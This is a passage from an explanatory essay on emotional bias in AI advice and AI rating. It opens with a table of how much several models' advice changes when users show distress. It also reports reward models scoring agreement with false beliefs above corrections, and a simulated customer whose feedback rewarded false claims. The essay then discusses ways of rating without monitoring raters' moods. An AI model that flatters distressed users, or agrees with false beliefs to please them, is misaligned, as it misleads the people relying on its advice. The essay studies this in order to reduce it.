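| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 |

Only Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change, and it tended to respond to signs of distress with more caution. More expensive models weren't reliably more resistant, since GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, their makers' top models in the study, both changed significantly. Each average comes from 18 conversations, so the exact order of the models is uncertain.

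The study tested models as advisers, not graders. A model that is too encouraging to a desperate user might still grade somebody else's answer fairly. But a grader usually reads the user's message as well as the answer, so the same emotional words could affect its grading. Shin and colleagues avoided this in their scoring by showing the grader only the reply. Developers could do the same, although a grader that can't see the user's message can't tell whether a sympathetic reply was appropriate.

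Their checks on the scoring also show how much judges can differ. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same conversations as the original judge, its averages were about ten points higher, but the effect of distress was nearly the same (13.9 points, compared with 12.9 for the original judge). Two people scored a sample of the replies about 24 points higher than the model judge did, but ranked them in a fairly similar order. Comparing answers scored by the same judge is therefore safer than relying on absolute scores.

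The evidence that judge and reward models favor agreement and good news is stronger than the evidence that they favor a cheerful tone. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested often scored agreement with a false belief above a correction. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, a language model played the customer, and its immediate feedback rewarded false claims. It had no mood to improve, but like a human customer it couldn't detect that the good news was untrue. Before using a model as a rater, a developer could give it plain and cheerful versions of the same answers and see which it rates higher.

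### When warmth is part of the answer

Some people will object that these measures would make chatbots colder. A person whose father has just died may need kindness more than information, and a rating that ignored kindness would be a bad one. The complaints about GPT-5 show that people miss warmth in everyday conversations too.

The objection is strongest against measures that remove or penalise tone everywhere, such as plain rewrites and a single correction for cheerfulness. It applies little to delayed ratings or feedback given after the outcome, because comfort that helped should still seem helpful the next day. Developers could also ask raters whether the tone suited the situation, separately from whether the advice was sound. A reward that required both would allow sympathy but not let it make up for a wrong answer.

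People disagree about how much a better mood is worth by itself. If a joke cheers up a woman with a ruined jumper, she has gained something even if the advice is useless, and a company may reasonably want its product to be pleasant. But she asked about the stain, so the advice needs to be useful too. If the rating doesn't distinguish pleasant answers from useful ones, the developer can't decide how to balance the two, and training will reward whichever is easier to produce.

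### Watching how raters feel

The other objection is that recording raters' moods, the most direct way to correct for them, is intrusive. Raters may not want an employer to know that they are miserable, especially if they suspect that unhappy people get less work. If they hide how they feel, the records will also be wrong.

The EU's AI Act forbids the most intrusive way of checking raters' moods. Since February 2025 it has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voices and typing rhythm. A company covered by the Act therefore can't use webcams and software to work out which annotators are cheerful, even if they consent. The guidelines also say that detecting burnout doesn't count as a safety reason, which would rule out using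 the same software to look for strained raters.

The ban doesn't stop an employer from asking annotators how they feel, because no AI is inferring their emotions. It probably also doesn't cover software that infers their mood from what they write, since the guidelines don't treat the content of text as biometric. The ban applies only in workplaces and education, so it doesn't cover people chatting with a model at home. Data-protection law still applies in all these cases, and even legal practices can make people feel watched.

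Developers can avoid most monitoring of raters' moods. Hiding the rating buttons until a rater has read both answers, asking specific questions and waiting for outcomes all work without anyone knowing how a particular rater feels. If a developer needs data on mood, a short anonymous study with volunteers would reveal less about each person than constant monitoring, and volunteers with nothing to lose are more likely to admit to having a bad day.
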